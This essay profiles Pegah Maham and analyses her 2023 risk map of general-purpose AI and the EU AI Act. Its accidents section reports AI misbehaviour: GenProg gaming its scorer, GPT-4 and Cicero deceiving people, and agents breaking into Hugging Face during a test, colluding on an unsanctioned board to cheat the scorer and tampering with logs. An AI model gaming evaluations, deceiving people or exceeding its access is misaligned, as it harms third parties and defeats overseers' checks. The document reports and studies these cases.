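# Pegah Maham on mapping general-purpose AI risks for European policy

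## Pegah Maham's career and the policy question she worked on

Pegah Maham is a technologist who works on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and the rules governments could set for it. In 2023 she directed the AI and data science work of Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV), a Berlin think tank for technology policy. She now works on policy at Google DeepMind. Her main contribution to the European debate is *Governing General Purpose AI*, a policy brief she wrote with Sabrina Küspert while the European Union was negotiating its first law on AI, the EU AI Act. The brief, which SNV published in July 2023, sorts the risks of models like OpenAI's GPT-4 into nine kinds under three headings.

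Legislators had begun by regulating AI products according to their purpose, but GPT-4 has no particular purpose. Companies use it to build language-learning apps, coding assistants and fraud checks. The duty to prevent harm from these products could fall on the company that sells them or on the company that trained the model. Maham and Küspert wanted lawmakers to see the whole range of possible harms before they settled the rules.

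### Data science at a think tank

SNV is a non-profit that turned to technology policy in 2015 to fill what interface's *about us* page describes as a gap in the German think tank market. It is funded by foundations, public funds and corporate donations, and describes its experts' work as independent of lobby groups and political parties. Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, supported the programme that produced the 2023 brief. Corporate funding is relevant to work on how to regulate large technology companies, and the brief does not name the corporate donors. Its conclusions do not favour the industry, however, as Maham and Küspert tell policymakers not to expect companies to handle the risks of general-purpose AI adequately through self-governance.

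In 2024 Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV) renamed itself interface because by then it worked across Europe. In its advance notice, it also said it wanted a name that people outside Germany could pronounce more easily. Both people who wrote the brief have since left the organisation.

Maham's early work there focused on data analysis and had little to do with regulating AI. Meetup's notice for *Building up Data Science Unit for Policy*, a talk she gave in July 2021, describes how she and her colleagues brought data analysis into a think tank that had used only qualitative methods. They had already scraped data on networks, found clusters of media use within German society and traced twenty years of trends in semiconductor research. The programme later drew on patent databases, job platforms, conference papers and its own surveys, according to interface's *Data Science*. Her study of AI talent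 in Germany is part of the same line of work. By August 2022 she was applying the approach to AI itself. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Data Science* events list includes her talk on using data science to monitor AI trends and on why security policy needs such monitoring.

She also co-founded the European Policy Data Science Network, which SNV and the Brussels think tank CEPS launched in June 2022. Governments, think tanks and NGOs were discovering data science later than the private sector, and CEPS's *Celebrating the launch of the European Policy Data Science Network* (2022) lists best practices, training and a community among the things they lacked. The network's members meet several times a year to compare successes and failures, and they train each other on topics from web scraping to the law.

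The German government had set aside about €240 million to establish data laboratories in every federal ministry and the Chancellery by 2024. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Data Science in Politik und Verwaltung* records that in July 2022 Maham, by then SNV's lead data scientist, discussed the Dutch experience with Henk de Ruiter of the Netherlands' employee insurance agency, where such teams already existed. Three months later, Maham and Andy Wang published *Data Science for Public Policy* (2022), a guide for the new laboratories. They proposed that data teams start from the people who will use a tool and the effect it should have, and keep to both from the first idea through to evaluation. They wanted ministries to recruit people who could translate an administrative problem into a technical one and explain the result to colleagues. They also warned that an undetected bias in a dataset can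 harm entire segments of the population, a concern that returns in the 2023 brief on a much larger scale.

### Trust labels with VDE

When the brief appeared, Maham was working with VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, on trust labels for the fairness and robustness of AI systems. VDE had published the method for such a label in April 2022. Sebastian Hallensleben, who led the project, told the journalist Markus Strehlitz (*Trust in AI*, 2022) that the label is modelled on the energy label on a refrigerator. It grades a product from A to G on each of several values, so buyers can compare products.

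The specification, Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022), *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, covers transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables, the four levels an assessor uses to turn an abstract value into something that can be checked. For transparency, one criterion is the documentation of data sets, and one indicator under it is whether the developer has documented where the data came from. The assessor gives an A for structured datasheets that cover the collector, the collection method and the handling of the data, and a G for no documentation. The assessor then combines the grades, first for each criterion and then for the value.

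The label sets no minimum grade. A bank could refuse to buy a credit-scoring system below a certain grade, and lawmakers could require a grade for certain uses, but VDE left those decisions to them. Hauschke and Hildebrandt list contributors from Bosch, Siemens, SAP and several universities, but not Maham or SNV, so the document shows the method VDE had during the collaboration, not what Maham added to it. In *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), VDE announced a voluntary quality standard for AI systems below the high-risk threshold.

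### Google DeepMind

According to MATS, a programme in which she mentors new AI safety researchers, Maham is now a Policy Development and Strategy Manager in Google DeepMind's Frontier Policy Development team. Her work there concerns the most capable models, particularly biosecurity and the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. Her topics include threat modelling (working out who could use a model to do harm, and how), testing by outside parties, and the security of model weights (the trained numbers a thief could use to run the model). MATS gives no date for her move, and a search for her name on the preprint server arXiv returns no papers.

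Some of this continues the 2023 brief, which already treats biological weapons and stolen models as routes to misuse. Her job has changed more than her subject. Maham and Küspert name Alphabet, with Google DeepMind, among the few companies that dominate the development of general-purpose AI, so Maham now works for one of the providers (companies or bodies that develop such models and put them on the market) whose legal duties she had argued for. The MATS profile lists topics but not her opinions, so it doesn't show whether she still holds her 2023 views, and her employer's policy statements can't be taken as hers.

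Küspert came to the brief with a different background. She had helped set up the Boston Consulting Group's responsible AI practice, and she was a fellow at SNV during a stay at the University of Oxford, according to her profile at the Mercator Kolleg, a fellowship programme for international affairs. She had also published a report with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, on the value chain of general purpose AI, meaning who builds the models, who builds on them, and who depends on whom. Much of the brief's argument involves this value chain.

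### What a general purpose AI model is

Maham and Küspert define general purpose AI models as models "designed for generality of their output" that have a wide range of possible applications. Their example is GPT-4, the model that the ChatGPT system runs on. Other companies have built their own products, called downstream applications, on GPT-4, including the language-learning app Duolingo and a visual assistant for blind people. The distinction between the model and the products built on it matters for nearly everything in the brief, because a rule can apply to either.

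Two other terms were also in use, and the distinctions between all three are loose. "Foundation model" refers to much the same models but emphasizes that others build on them. "Generative AI" refers to the ability to produce content such as text or images, and is broader in one respect because it covers applications as well as models. Maham and Küspert preferred "general purpose" because it marks the contrast with AI systems that have an intended purpose, the category European law had started from.

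Few organisations can train such models, because training takes a lot of computing power, data and expertise, but many people use them. ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch. The brief repeatedly refers to "potentially thousands" of downstream applications. This is an extrapolation, since the market map it cites counted just over 800 in July 2023, up from 300 in January. The exact figure does not affect the argument, because a handful of providers supplied the models for a large and fast-growing number of products.

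### Why these models are hard to govern

Maham and Küspert discuss opacity first. A general purpose AI model is a neural network that developers train on data instead of writing out its rules, so even they find it hard to interpret. The brief contrasts this with regression trees, an older kind of model in which a person can follow the branches from the input to the answer. Without a similar way to trace a neural network's reasoning, nobody can fully predict what it will do or explain afterwards why it did it. Hallensleben made a similar admission to Strehlitz about the VDE label, saying that a developer can disclose all the training data and still be unable to explain why a neural network turned down a particular loan applicant.

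Testing only partly makes up for the fact that nobody can read the model, because some abilities stay hidden until someone does something further with it. Retraining on specialised data, known as fine-tuning, markedly improved performance on mathematical problems and medical questions. Changing the prompt, the text a user types in, can also bring out abilities; models that were told to reason step by step solved problems they had previously failed. Access to tools such as a browser, a database or a programming environment further extends what a model can do. A test before release therefore measures what the testers managed to draw out, and a later user may draw out more. This seems the most awkward of the properties for a regulator, because product law relies heavily on checks made before a product goes on sale.

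Maham and Küspert describe AI systems as having more agency when they plan further ahead, need fewer instructions on how to reach a goal, and work with less human oversight of the steps in between. Their examples are a model that played the strategy game Diplomacy at a human level and AutoGPT, an open-source program that let GPT-4 draw up a plan, revise it and carry out the steps without human intervention. They called AutoGPT "still significantly limited", which was a fair description in mid-2023. They worried that people would use such systems in high-stakes settings before the systems were reliable, and would relax supervision too early.

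The last of these properties concerns the chain from model to product. A company that builds on a general-purpose AI model usually reuses it whole or modifies it slightly, so its product inherits flaws from the model's design and training. The company often cannot fix these flaws because it lacks access to the training process and may not know how the provider trained the model. One flaw can therefore appear in thousands of products at once. If this is right, a law that places every duty on the seller of the final product gives that company some duties it cannot meet.

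The brief also covers the pace of progress, which had surprised even experts, and the link between model size and risk. Larger models need more computing power and tend to be more capable, and Maham and Küspert infer that risks grow with capability. They concede in a footnote that researchers disagree about whether the relation between scale and capability will hold. The inference from capability to risk is persuasive for misuse, because a more capable model can be more useful to someone who intends harm. It is less obvious for discrimination, because small, less capable models can also produce discriminatory results.

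### The AI Act in July 2023

An EU law of this kind starts with a draft from the European Commission. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the directly elected European Parliament each adopt a position on it, and the institutions then negotiate a common text. By July 2023 all three had set out their positions on the AI Act.

The Commission's 2021 draft, written before ChatGPT existed, dealt with AI systems that have an intended purpose. This works well for a program that sorts job applications, because its purpose is known and lawmakers can ask what might go wrong with it. The VDE label rests on a similar assumption. One of its questions is whether a developer has analysed how well the data fit the "operational domain", the settings in which the system will run. A provider of a general-purpose AI model has no single domain to name.

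The Council adopted its position in December 2022 and the Parliament followed on 14 June 2023, five weeks before the brief came out. Maham and Küspert report that both proposed direct rules for general purpose AI models, which the Parliament called foundation models. Under the Parliament's version, providers would have to show that, before and throughout development, they had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The Parliament also wanted independent experts involved in evaluating the models, and a new AI Office to monitor them and report every year on how their development and use were changing.

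None of this was law when the brief came out. The three institutions were still negotiating the final text, and Maham and Küspert did not expect the Act to apply for another two to three years. To cover the gap, the EU and the United States had discussed a voluntary code of conduct for generative AI. The G7 governments had begun a process to study the technology, and Britain had set up a taskforce on foundation models with an initial £100 million.

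## The three kinds of risk in the 2023 map

Maham and Küspert sort the risks of general purpose AI models by asking which would remain if the technology worked better. Risks from unreliability are harms that nobody intends, which occur because even a model's developers cannot fully predict or control its behaviour. If developers solved that problem, criminals could still use a model to commit fraud, so misuse risks would remain. Even if nobody misused a model, a few companies would still control the technology, and people might adopt it faster than schools and labour markets could adjust. Maham and Küspert call these last harms systemic risks, a term the AI Act defines differently.

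If they are right, AI policy cannot rely on better engineering alone, because six of the nine risks do not depend on a model malfunctioning. However, the rule does not divide the risks cleanly, and they concede that the categories are "not fully separable".

### Risks from unreliability

Discrimination and stereotype reproduction come from the training data. A model that learns from the internet picks up the biases there and can repeat them in hiring decisions, teaching materials or news. Maham and Küspert cite an experiment that compared images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with American employment figures. Women make up 39% of doctors but appeared in only 7% of the images of doctors. For judges the figures were 34% and 3%. People discriminate too, and Maham and Küspert accept that AI could sometimes reduce discrimination, but they argue that one biased model can affect more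 people than any group of biased humans. The images are good evidence of stereotyping but weaker evidence of discrimination in hiring, where the brief's example of ethnic bias is hypothetical.

The map puts misinformation and privacy violations under one heading. Models can produce false statements that sound authoritative, and users check them less as the models improve. Meta withdrew the public demo of Galactica, a model for scientific work, after three days because it made up facts, formulas and articles. Privacy violations involve true information, such as phone numbers, addresses and medical documents, which models can memorise from their training data. A developer cannot search a trained neural network for someone's name and delete it. The two risks may not belong together, because making a model more accurate would reduce misinformation but would not protect a person whose address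 it reveals.

Accidents get the most technical treatment. A robot that relies on a general-purpose AI model might injure a factory worker it fails to recognise, and a model that manages a power grid might cause a blackout. Competition makes accidents more likely, because a company or country that fears falling behind has a reason to use a model that works only most of the time and to cut back on human oversight. Maham and Küspert had to extrapolate, because nobody had yet put these models in charge of critical large-scale systems. They describe three ways a model can fail.

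AI models can behave unexpectedly when given unusual inputs. Researchers found "glitch tokens", odd strings of text that made ChatGPT give strange answers to questions it normally handled well. Image classifiers can also mislabel a picture after changes that a person would barely notice. Testers cannot try every combination of text and images, so a model that behaves well in testing may still behave badly on other inputs.

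Reward misspecification occurs when developers reward something measurable instead of what they want, and the system finds a way to score well without doing the job. The brief's example is GenProg, a program that repairs faulty code. Its developers scored it on how closely its output matched a set of model solutions. GenProg deleted the solution files and output nothing, which counted as a perfect match. Maham and Küspert also imagine a system that controls a patient's medication and gives a surge of the drug just before each measurement, so that the reading is ideal but the level in between is not. GenProg shows clearly how the problem arises, but it is an evolutionary program for one narrow task, so it could not show how often general-purpose AI models would do the same.

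Instrumental goals are subgoals that help with almost any other goal, such as acquiring money, computer access or influence. The worry is that a capable system could seek power even if nobody gave it a harmful goal, because power makes its assigned goal easier to reach. Maham and Küspert say the evidence was "limited to early experimental setups". Anthropic had tested models for a stated desire for power and wealth. In an evaluation of GPT-4, the model got an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have a visual impairment. Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing model, explained a ten-minute outage by telling another player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The GPT-4 and Cicero episodes show that models can deceive people, but they do not show a model seeking power, and it is hard to see what goal Cicero's excuse served.

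### The Hugging Face break-in

Evidence now also comes from outside such experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a software flaw from a description of it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI at first reported that the agents had broken in to steal the solutions.

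METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then investigated on site with Greenblatt, a researcher from Redwood Research. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents found a universal cheat for the test within four hours. They then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents were involved, each in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept them apart. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board and that 700 took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents were trying to understand how the scorer worked, but that conclusion needs some caution because 7% of the transcripts METR examined were fakes.

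In July 2023 Maham and Küspert wrote that no system had shown signs of "genuine agency", which was a reasonable judgement at the time. They never explained what would make agency genuine, but days of coordinated work that no human had ordered seem to meet their criteria of long-term planning and reduced human oversight, so the judgement is now out of date.

The incident also supports their account of accidents. The agents pursued a score in a way their developers did not want, much as GenProg did. They also gained access to another organisation's computers because it helped them towards that score, which makes the access more or less an instrumental goal. This falls well short of a general drive for power, but it is much better evidence than Cicero's claim to have a girlfriend.

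The break-in is harder to place on the map. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so by the sorting rule it was an accident. But for Hugging Face it was a cyber attack, and the defences against such an attack are largely the same whether or not a criminal is behind it.

### Misuse risks

Under cyber crime, Maham and Küspert distinguish crimes that use IT systems, such as fraud, from attacks on the systems themselves. A fraudster needs a persuasive message and usually a fake website for it to link to. A general purpose AI model can write the message in the style of the victim's bank, adapt it to the victim and help build the site. Maham and Küspert were confident that this would make fraud cheaper and more convincing, but they were less sure about attacks on IT systems. People had already used ChatGPT to help write malware, but criminals could already buy it cheaply, so it was "not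 yet clear" how much difference the models would make.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that criminal groups and state-associated attackers actively use general-purpose AI in their operations. Philip Fox, one of that report's core writers, notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the previous year's edition had discussed the risk in largely hypothetical terms.

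In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines whether the model justified this caution. It estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, which are ways of using a flaw in a program to break in, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, also found a marked improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

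The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. In May 2026 the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 262% above its 2025 level. But the restricted release came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so some of the increase may have come from people searching harder. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, tried the model, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI conclude that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that this one may improve on them mostly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

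The question that Maham and Küspert left open is therefore only partly answered. AI has greatly improved the ability to exploit flaws, but Bengio and colleagues still consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. The cheap supply of malware was a good reason to expect little change in ordinary crime, but a weaker reason to expect the same of attacks on well-defended software, where an attacker needs an exploit that is not already for sale.

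The biosecurity concern is that models make dangerous knowledge easier to obtain and understand, so more people could try to produce a biological weapon. Maham and Küspert's most relevant example is OpenAI's acknowledgement that GPT-4 could gather public but hard-to-find information and present it in a form a non-expert could follow. They also cite specialised scientific models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. AlphaFold shows that AI can speed up research, but not that a general-purpose model would help a layperson. Bengio and colleagues have since reported that several developers added safeguards to models released in 2025 because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would meaningfully help novices. It is still hard to assess how much the need for materials holds novices back.

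Politically motivated misuse covers disinformation and surveillance. A Russian "troll factory" that tried to influence the 2016 American election had a monthly budget of more than a million dollars. Maham and Küspert expect general-purpose AI models to reduce such costs, which would let more groups run these campaigns, and to make the messages more persuasive by adapting them to each reader. In surveillance, analysis is the expensive part. Older software struggles with irony, context and unfamiliar languages, so a state that wants to read everyone's messages needs many employees. A model that can interpret nuance removes much of that need. Experiments support the claim about persuasion. Bengio and colleagues find that AI systems are often at least as persuasive as non-expert humans, though they describe real-world manipulation as documented but not yet widespread.

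### Systemic risks

The risk of economic power centralisation and inequality begins with the small number of providers, which decide who may use their models and on what terms. Maham and Küspert expect most of the profit to go to these providers and to the companies that build downstream applications. If models replace workers, income moves from workers to the owners of the models, and poorer countries that depend on labour-intensive industries could lose the most. Maham and Küspert also cite a survey in which Americans with higher incomes and more education were more familiar with ChatGPT. The survey measured awareness of a product that was then only a few months old, so it doesn't show that the economic benefits are unequal.

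"Ideological homogenization from value embedding" refers to the influence developers have when they choose a model's values. Developers usually fine-tune a model after its main training, using either human raters who follow guidelines or another AI model that applies a list of principles. Whoever writes the guidelines has to take positions on disputed matters, and those positions can reach millions of people through one model.

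Maham tested this herself by asking ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, why rent caps are bad. It listed only arguments against them. When she asked why rent caps are good, it gave arguments on both sides. The example is useful, but it is only one pair of questions, and the asymmetry might disappear with different wording. Better evidence comes from a study, also in the brief, in which ChatGPT answered the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that matches voters to parties. Its answers were closest to the Greens' positions, and the result was stable across repeated trials.

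In Maham and Küspert's account of value embedding, developers fine-tune models partly to remove unintended bias. The remedy for discrimination, a risk from unreliability, therefore helps to create a systemic risk. Providers could reduce their central influence by offering different values to different users, but this might enclose each user in an echo chamber. Maham and Küspert treat this as homogenisation at the level of the individual, but it is the opposite problem to central influence, and a policymaker who reduces one may well increase the other.

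Disruptions from outpaced societal adaptation could occur even if the technology is beneficial overall. Many schools and universities banned ChatGPT for fear of plagiarism before they had worked out how to teach with it. The category also includes people losing work before retraining or social protection reaches them, and people becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots. Maham and Küspert note that experts disagree about the size of the effect on jobs. The evidence was still mixed in early 2026, when Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment but some signs of lower demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing.

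### Hard cases

A jailbreak is an input that gets around a model's safeguards. When a criminal jailbreaks a model, the criminal's intention makes it misuse, but the jailbreak works only because the model fails to behave as its developer intended. Maham and Küspert say in a footnote that unreliability matters to misuse only insofar as people can circumvent safeguards. That exception is large, because a perfectly reliable model would refuse what its developer wanted it to refuse, and the remaining misuse would have to come through models without adequate safeguards, including open and stolen ones. Work on reliability would therefore also reduce misuse, and the claim that misuse can occur regardless of a model's reliability holds mainly for models without adequate safeguards.

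Maham and Küspert put disinformation, which is false information spread on purpose, under misuse, and a model's own errors under unreliability. Misinformation and disinformation can be hard to tell apart because the same false sentence could be either, and it can change category when someone who believes it passes it on. Maham and Küspert use the terms inconsistently in their section on disinformation, where they cite a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which briefly moved the American stock market, as a case of spreading "misinformation". The distinction is still useful because a provider can reduce a model's errors but cannot observe the motives of everyone who shares its output.

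The most difficult case to classify is the reported suicide of a Belgian man after six weeks of intensive conversation with a chatbot. Maham and Küspert cite it twice, under misinformation as an example of the danger of trusting a model's output without questioning it, and under societal adaptation as an example of the effects of human-like chatbots on mental health. Under the sorting rule, the death belongs with unreliability if the chatbot's answers departed from what its developers intended, and with systemic risks if the harm came from an attachment to a product that worked as designed. Both could be true, and Maham and Küspert do not describe the conversations in enough detail to decide. The distinction matters for policy because correcting a model's answers would not prevent dependence on a chatbot whose answers need no correction.

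### The missing ranking

Maham and Küspert ask policymakers to identify the risks, "weigh their implications, prioritise and address them adequately". The main limit of the brief is that it does not rank the nine risks or estimate their probability or severity. Student plagiarism and the possible extinction of humanity appear on the same map with nothing to indicate how much attention each deserves. Maham and Küspert also want policymakers to ensure that all risks are covered, which is little help to a ministry that can work on only two.

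They call the map a "starting point". That reply is partly fair, because experts disagreed about many of these risks in 2023 and a numerical ranking would have suggested more knowledge than anyone had. Other taxonomies avoid ranking too. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) lists its 13 categories alphabetically because the risks' relative importance may vary with context and time. Bengio and colleagues warn that including a risk does not imply that it is likely or severe.

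But grading the evidence is a middle course between a ranking and a plain list. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), on which the brief draws heavily, separates risks already observed in language models from those only anticipated. Bengio and colleagues set out the evidence and its gaps for each risk. Maham and Küspert make similar remarks in passing, for instance on instrumental goals and attacks on IT systems, but a reader has to collect them. The map would have been considerably more useful for setting priorities if they had put these judgements next to each of the nine risks.

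### Comparison with other taxonomies

Weidinger and colleagues describe 21 risks in six areas: discrimination, information hazards (such as privacy leaks), misinformation, malicious uses, human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. These areas mostly name types of harm, whereas Maham and Küspert group risks by how the harm comes about. Their three headings are easier to remember and more helpful for working out who could prevent the harm, but they lose some detail. For example, Weidinger and colleagues give harms from interacting with human-like systems their own area, while the 2023 brief puts misplaced trust in chatbots under both misinformation and disinformation, and emotional dependence under societal adaptation.

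The map omits environmental harm, although Maham and Küspert call it "comprehensive" in the brief's subtitle. The omission is strange because they quote the European Parliament's proposal that providers should reduce foreseeable risks to the environment.

The *International AI Safety Report* has a structure much closer to the brief's. Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which correspond roughly to the brief's misuse, unreliability and systemic risks. However, they limit the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, so it leaves out bias and privacy, which make up a good part of the brief's unreliability category. Its chapters on systemic risks cover labour markets and human autonomy, and none is devoted to the concentration of economic power. The 2025 edition covered privacy, but as a systemic risk.

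The border problems recur there. Bengio and colleagues say their categories are not "exhaustive or mutually exclusive", and they discuss unintended psychological dependence on AI in a chapter on malicious use. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) avoids some of this trouble by recording separately whether a human or an AI system causes a risk, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after release. Under that scheme, the Hugging Face break-in and an ordinary cyber attack could be recorded as the same type of harm with different causes. Even so, about a fifth of its risks fell into an "other" category because the cause was ambiguous or lay in the interaction between people and AI.

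The 2023 brief appears to have had a modest influence on other research. Slattery and colleagues include it among the 74 frameworks from which they built their database of 1,725 risks. Uuk and colleagues list it among the eight main papers they checked when choosing search terms for their review. Its categories resemble those of the *International AI Safety Report*, but this doesn't establish further influence, since misuse, malfunction and wider social effects are fairly natural ways to divide the subject. interface was one of the civil society organisations that reviewed the 2026 edition, but that doesn't show that the report's categories came from the brief.

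## The case for binding rules and what the EU AI Act adopted

Maham and Küspert end the 2023 brief by arguing that the law should place duties on the providers of general purpose AI models. Their argument, about a page long, depends more on the value chain than on any one of the nine risks. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 contains such duties, but lawmakers used the term "systemic risk" for largely different harms than Maham and Küspert did.

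### Why providers should have legal duties

Maham and Küspert don't set their argument out in steps, but it has five premises:

1. A few providers supply the models for potentially thousands of applications.
2. An application inherits flaws from the design and training of its model.
3. The company that built the application cannot repair those flaws.
4. Only the provider has the information, access and expertise to repair them.
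5. Much of the harm falls on users, other companies and the public, so providers that govern themselves may neglect it.

If all five are true, a law that regulates only the finished product does not cover the company that could prevent the harm, and that company has too little reason to act on its own.

The small number of providers is hard to dispute, but the evidence that downstream companies cannot repair inherited flaws is weaker. Maham and Küspert mainly cite a policy paper in which the AI Now Institute, an American research group, argued against excluding these models from the AI Act. They don't cite a study of companies that tried to repair such a flaw and failed.

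The claim is plausible for some flaws. A company that builds on GPT-4 cannot remove a memorised address from the model. But it can filter the model's answers, limit what its product does or leave important decisions to a person. An employer can also decide not to rank job applicants with a biased model. Maham and Küspert write only that providers "might be the only ones capable" of reducing the risks effectively, and their argument doesn't need a stronger claim. If only the provider can fix some serious flaws, it should have duties, though the seller of the final product should keep some too.

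A provider's access also depends on how it releases a model. If customers use the model through an interface while it stays on the provider's computers, the provider can watch for misuse and respond. Maham and Küspert say in their discussion of misuse that the provider largely loses this control once anyone can download the model. Legal duties for open models therefore have to apply mainly before release.

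The argument about neglected harm is also a familiar one for regulating pollution. A downstream company has few alternative suppliers, but it can at least complain to the one it uses. A victim of fraud committed with the model has no contract with the provider. Lawsuits and bad publicity give providers some reason to care about such victims, and the brief would be more convincing if it explained why these pressures are too weak.

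### The objection from Berlin, Paris and Rome

In November 2023, four months after the brief came out, France, Germany and Italy agreed on a joint paper opposing statutory rules for foundation models. They preferred "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). The word "mandatory" is a bit misleading. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains that the rules would bind only companies that signed up to them, with no sanctions at first.

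TechInformed quotes the three governments as writing that the risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology". They were rejecting the second premise, that products inherit dangerous flaws from the model. If a model is harmless until someone applies it, lawmakers can regulate the application and the provider has nothing to repair. The governments' position is hard to defend as a general claim. A model that has memorised a phone number can reveal it in any product built on it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, with no downstream application involved.

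The governments also wanted developers to publish model cards, which give information about a model. These would help with part of the fourth premise because downstream companies would know more about what they were buying, though they still could not retrain the model.

The better objection is the governments' complaint about "untested norms", which is compatible with all five premises. Even if only the provider can repair a model, lawmakers may not know enough to tell the provider what to do. Maham and Küspert say that tests cannot cover every input and can miss abilities that only retraining, experimentation or added tools bring out. A legal duty to test could therefore reward companies for passing tests that measure little. The EU eventually responded by putting general duties in the law and leaving the methods to a code that experts could write later. This reduces the risk of writing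 bad methods into law, but someone still has to find good ones.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the three governments' position to pressure from their domestic AI companies. Such pressure may explain the timing, but it doesn't refute the objection. The European Commission responded with a compromise that kept stricter rules for more powerful models but weakened the regulation overall.

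### Five measures beyond the Act

Maham and Küspert also claim that even a strong AI Act would not be enough, because the risks are too varied and unpredictable for one law. They suggest five further measures:

- education programmes for decision-makers and the public
- redistributive policies
- industrial policy for trustworthy AI
- funding for research on AI ethics and safety
- international agreements

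Maham and Küspert list all five in a single sentence, which they repeat almost unchanged in the summary, introduction and conclusion. They don't say what governments should redistribute, how much research money governments should provide or which countries should agree on what. Their only practical suggestion is that the European Commission's 2024–2029 term would be a good time to start.

This is a weakness, because the measures address harms that duties on providers mostly can't. A provider can test its model for dangerous abilities, but testing won't replace the income of someone who loses their job to the model, whereas redistribution might. The brief is therefore weakest on the policies that seem most necessary for the systemic risks it identifies.

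The Act addresses education only in a small way. It originally required companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, reduced this to a duty to take measures that support AI literacy. Lawmakers justified the change by citing the burden on smaller companies. Neither version provides a programme for the general public.

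### The conversation with Max Tegmark

On 27 April 2023, three months before the brief, Maham moderated an online discussion with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute. The institute had recently published an open letter asking AI labs to pause for at least six months from training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The transcript is in Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Is halting AI development the right aim for Europe’s AI policy?*. Most of the opinions in it are Tegmark's.

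Tegmark wanted governments to treat AI like biotechnology. A company must show the authorities that a vaccine is safe before selling it, and Tegmark thought AI companies should carry the same burden of proof. Tegmark also wanted outside experts to audit the models, since a company has a financial interest in approving its own product. Tegmark said that company leaders understood the risks but that any company that paused alone would lose to its competitors. This competitive pressure is another reason to doubt self-governance. Maham and Küspert mention it as a cause of accidents but don't use it in their closing argument.

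AI developers need data, talented people and many chips, and Tegmark proposes that governments oversee the computing power. Data is too easy to copy to be controlled, and making every researcher register with the government would be "kind of Orwellian". But training a leading model takes enormous computing facilities that few organisations can afford. Governments could therefore ask chip sellers to know their customers, as sellers of explosives do, and would at least learn who was training which models.

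As moderator, Maham often put the opposing case to Tegmark, so a few remarks in her own voice show her views better than her questions do. When Tegmark compared AI with nuclear and biological research, she replied that regulation was "not as easy" with such a general technology, because businesses that wanted to innovate would fight it. She guessed that external audits would bring more scrutiny than internal ones. When an audience member said policymakers seemed to lack confidence in their ability to regulate new technology, Maham said she had observed this too.

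Maham disagreed with Tegmark most substantially about mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Tegmark described progress as incredibly fast and hoped it would make future systems easier to trust. Maham was curious to see the progress, but said that from what she knew, the field had not yet produced enough helpful insights. If she was right, regulators had to judge models mainly by how they behaved in tests, which makes the complaint about untested norms more serious.

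Maham said that the burden of proof "can be shifted", and Tegmark answered that it should be. She did not say whether she supported the pause.

### What became law

The final Act has two levels of duties for providers of general purpose AI models. Both have applied since 2 August 2025.

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider to keep technical documentation for the authorities, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers must also give downstream companies enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. This requirement addresses the brief's argument about missing information and resembles the model cards that the three governments had proposed, except that it is mandatory. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless their model has systemic risk.

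The second level covers the most capable models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It can change the threshold, which it says in *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* is under review.

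The threshold, like the brief, is based on the disputed inference that larger models pose more risk. The Commission's power to designate smaller models is a sensible precaution in case that inference is wrong.

Providers above the threshold must notify the Commission and protect their models against cyber attacks. RGPD's *Article 55* lists the other main duties. Providers must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use. They must also report serious incidents. These duties cover much of what Maham and Küspert wanted. They fall short of Tegmark's vaccine model because providers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

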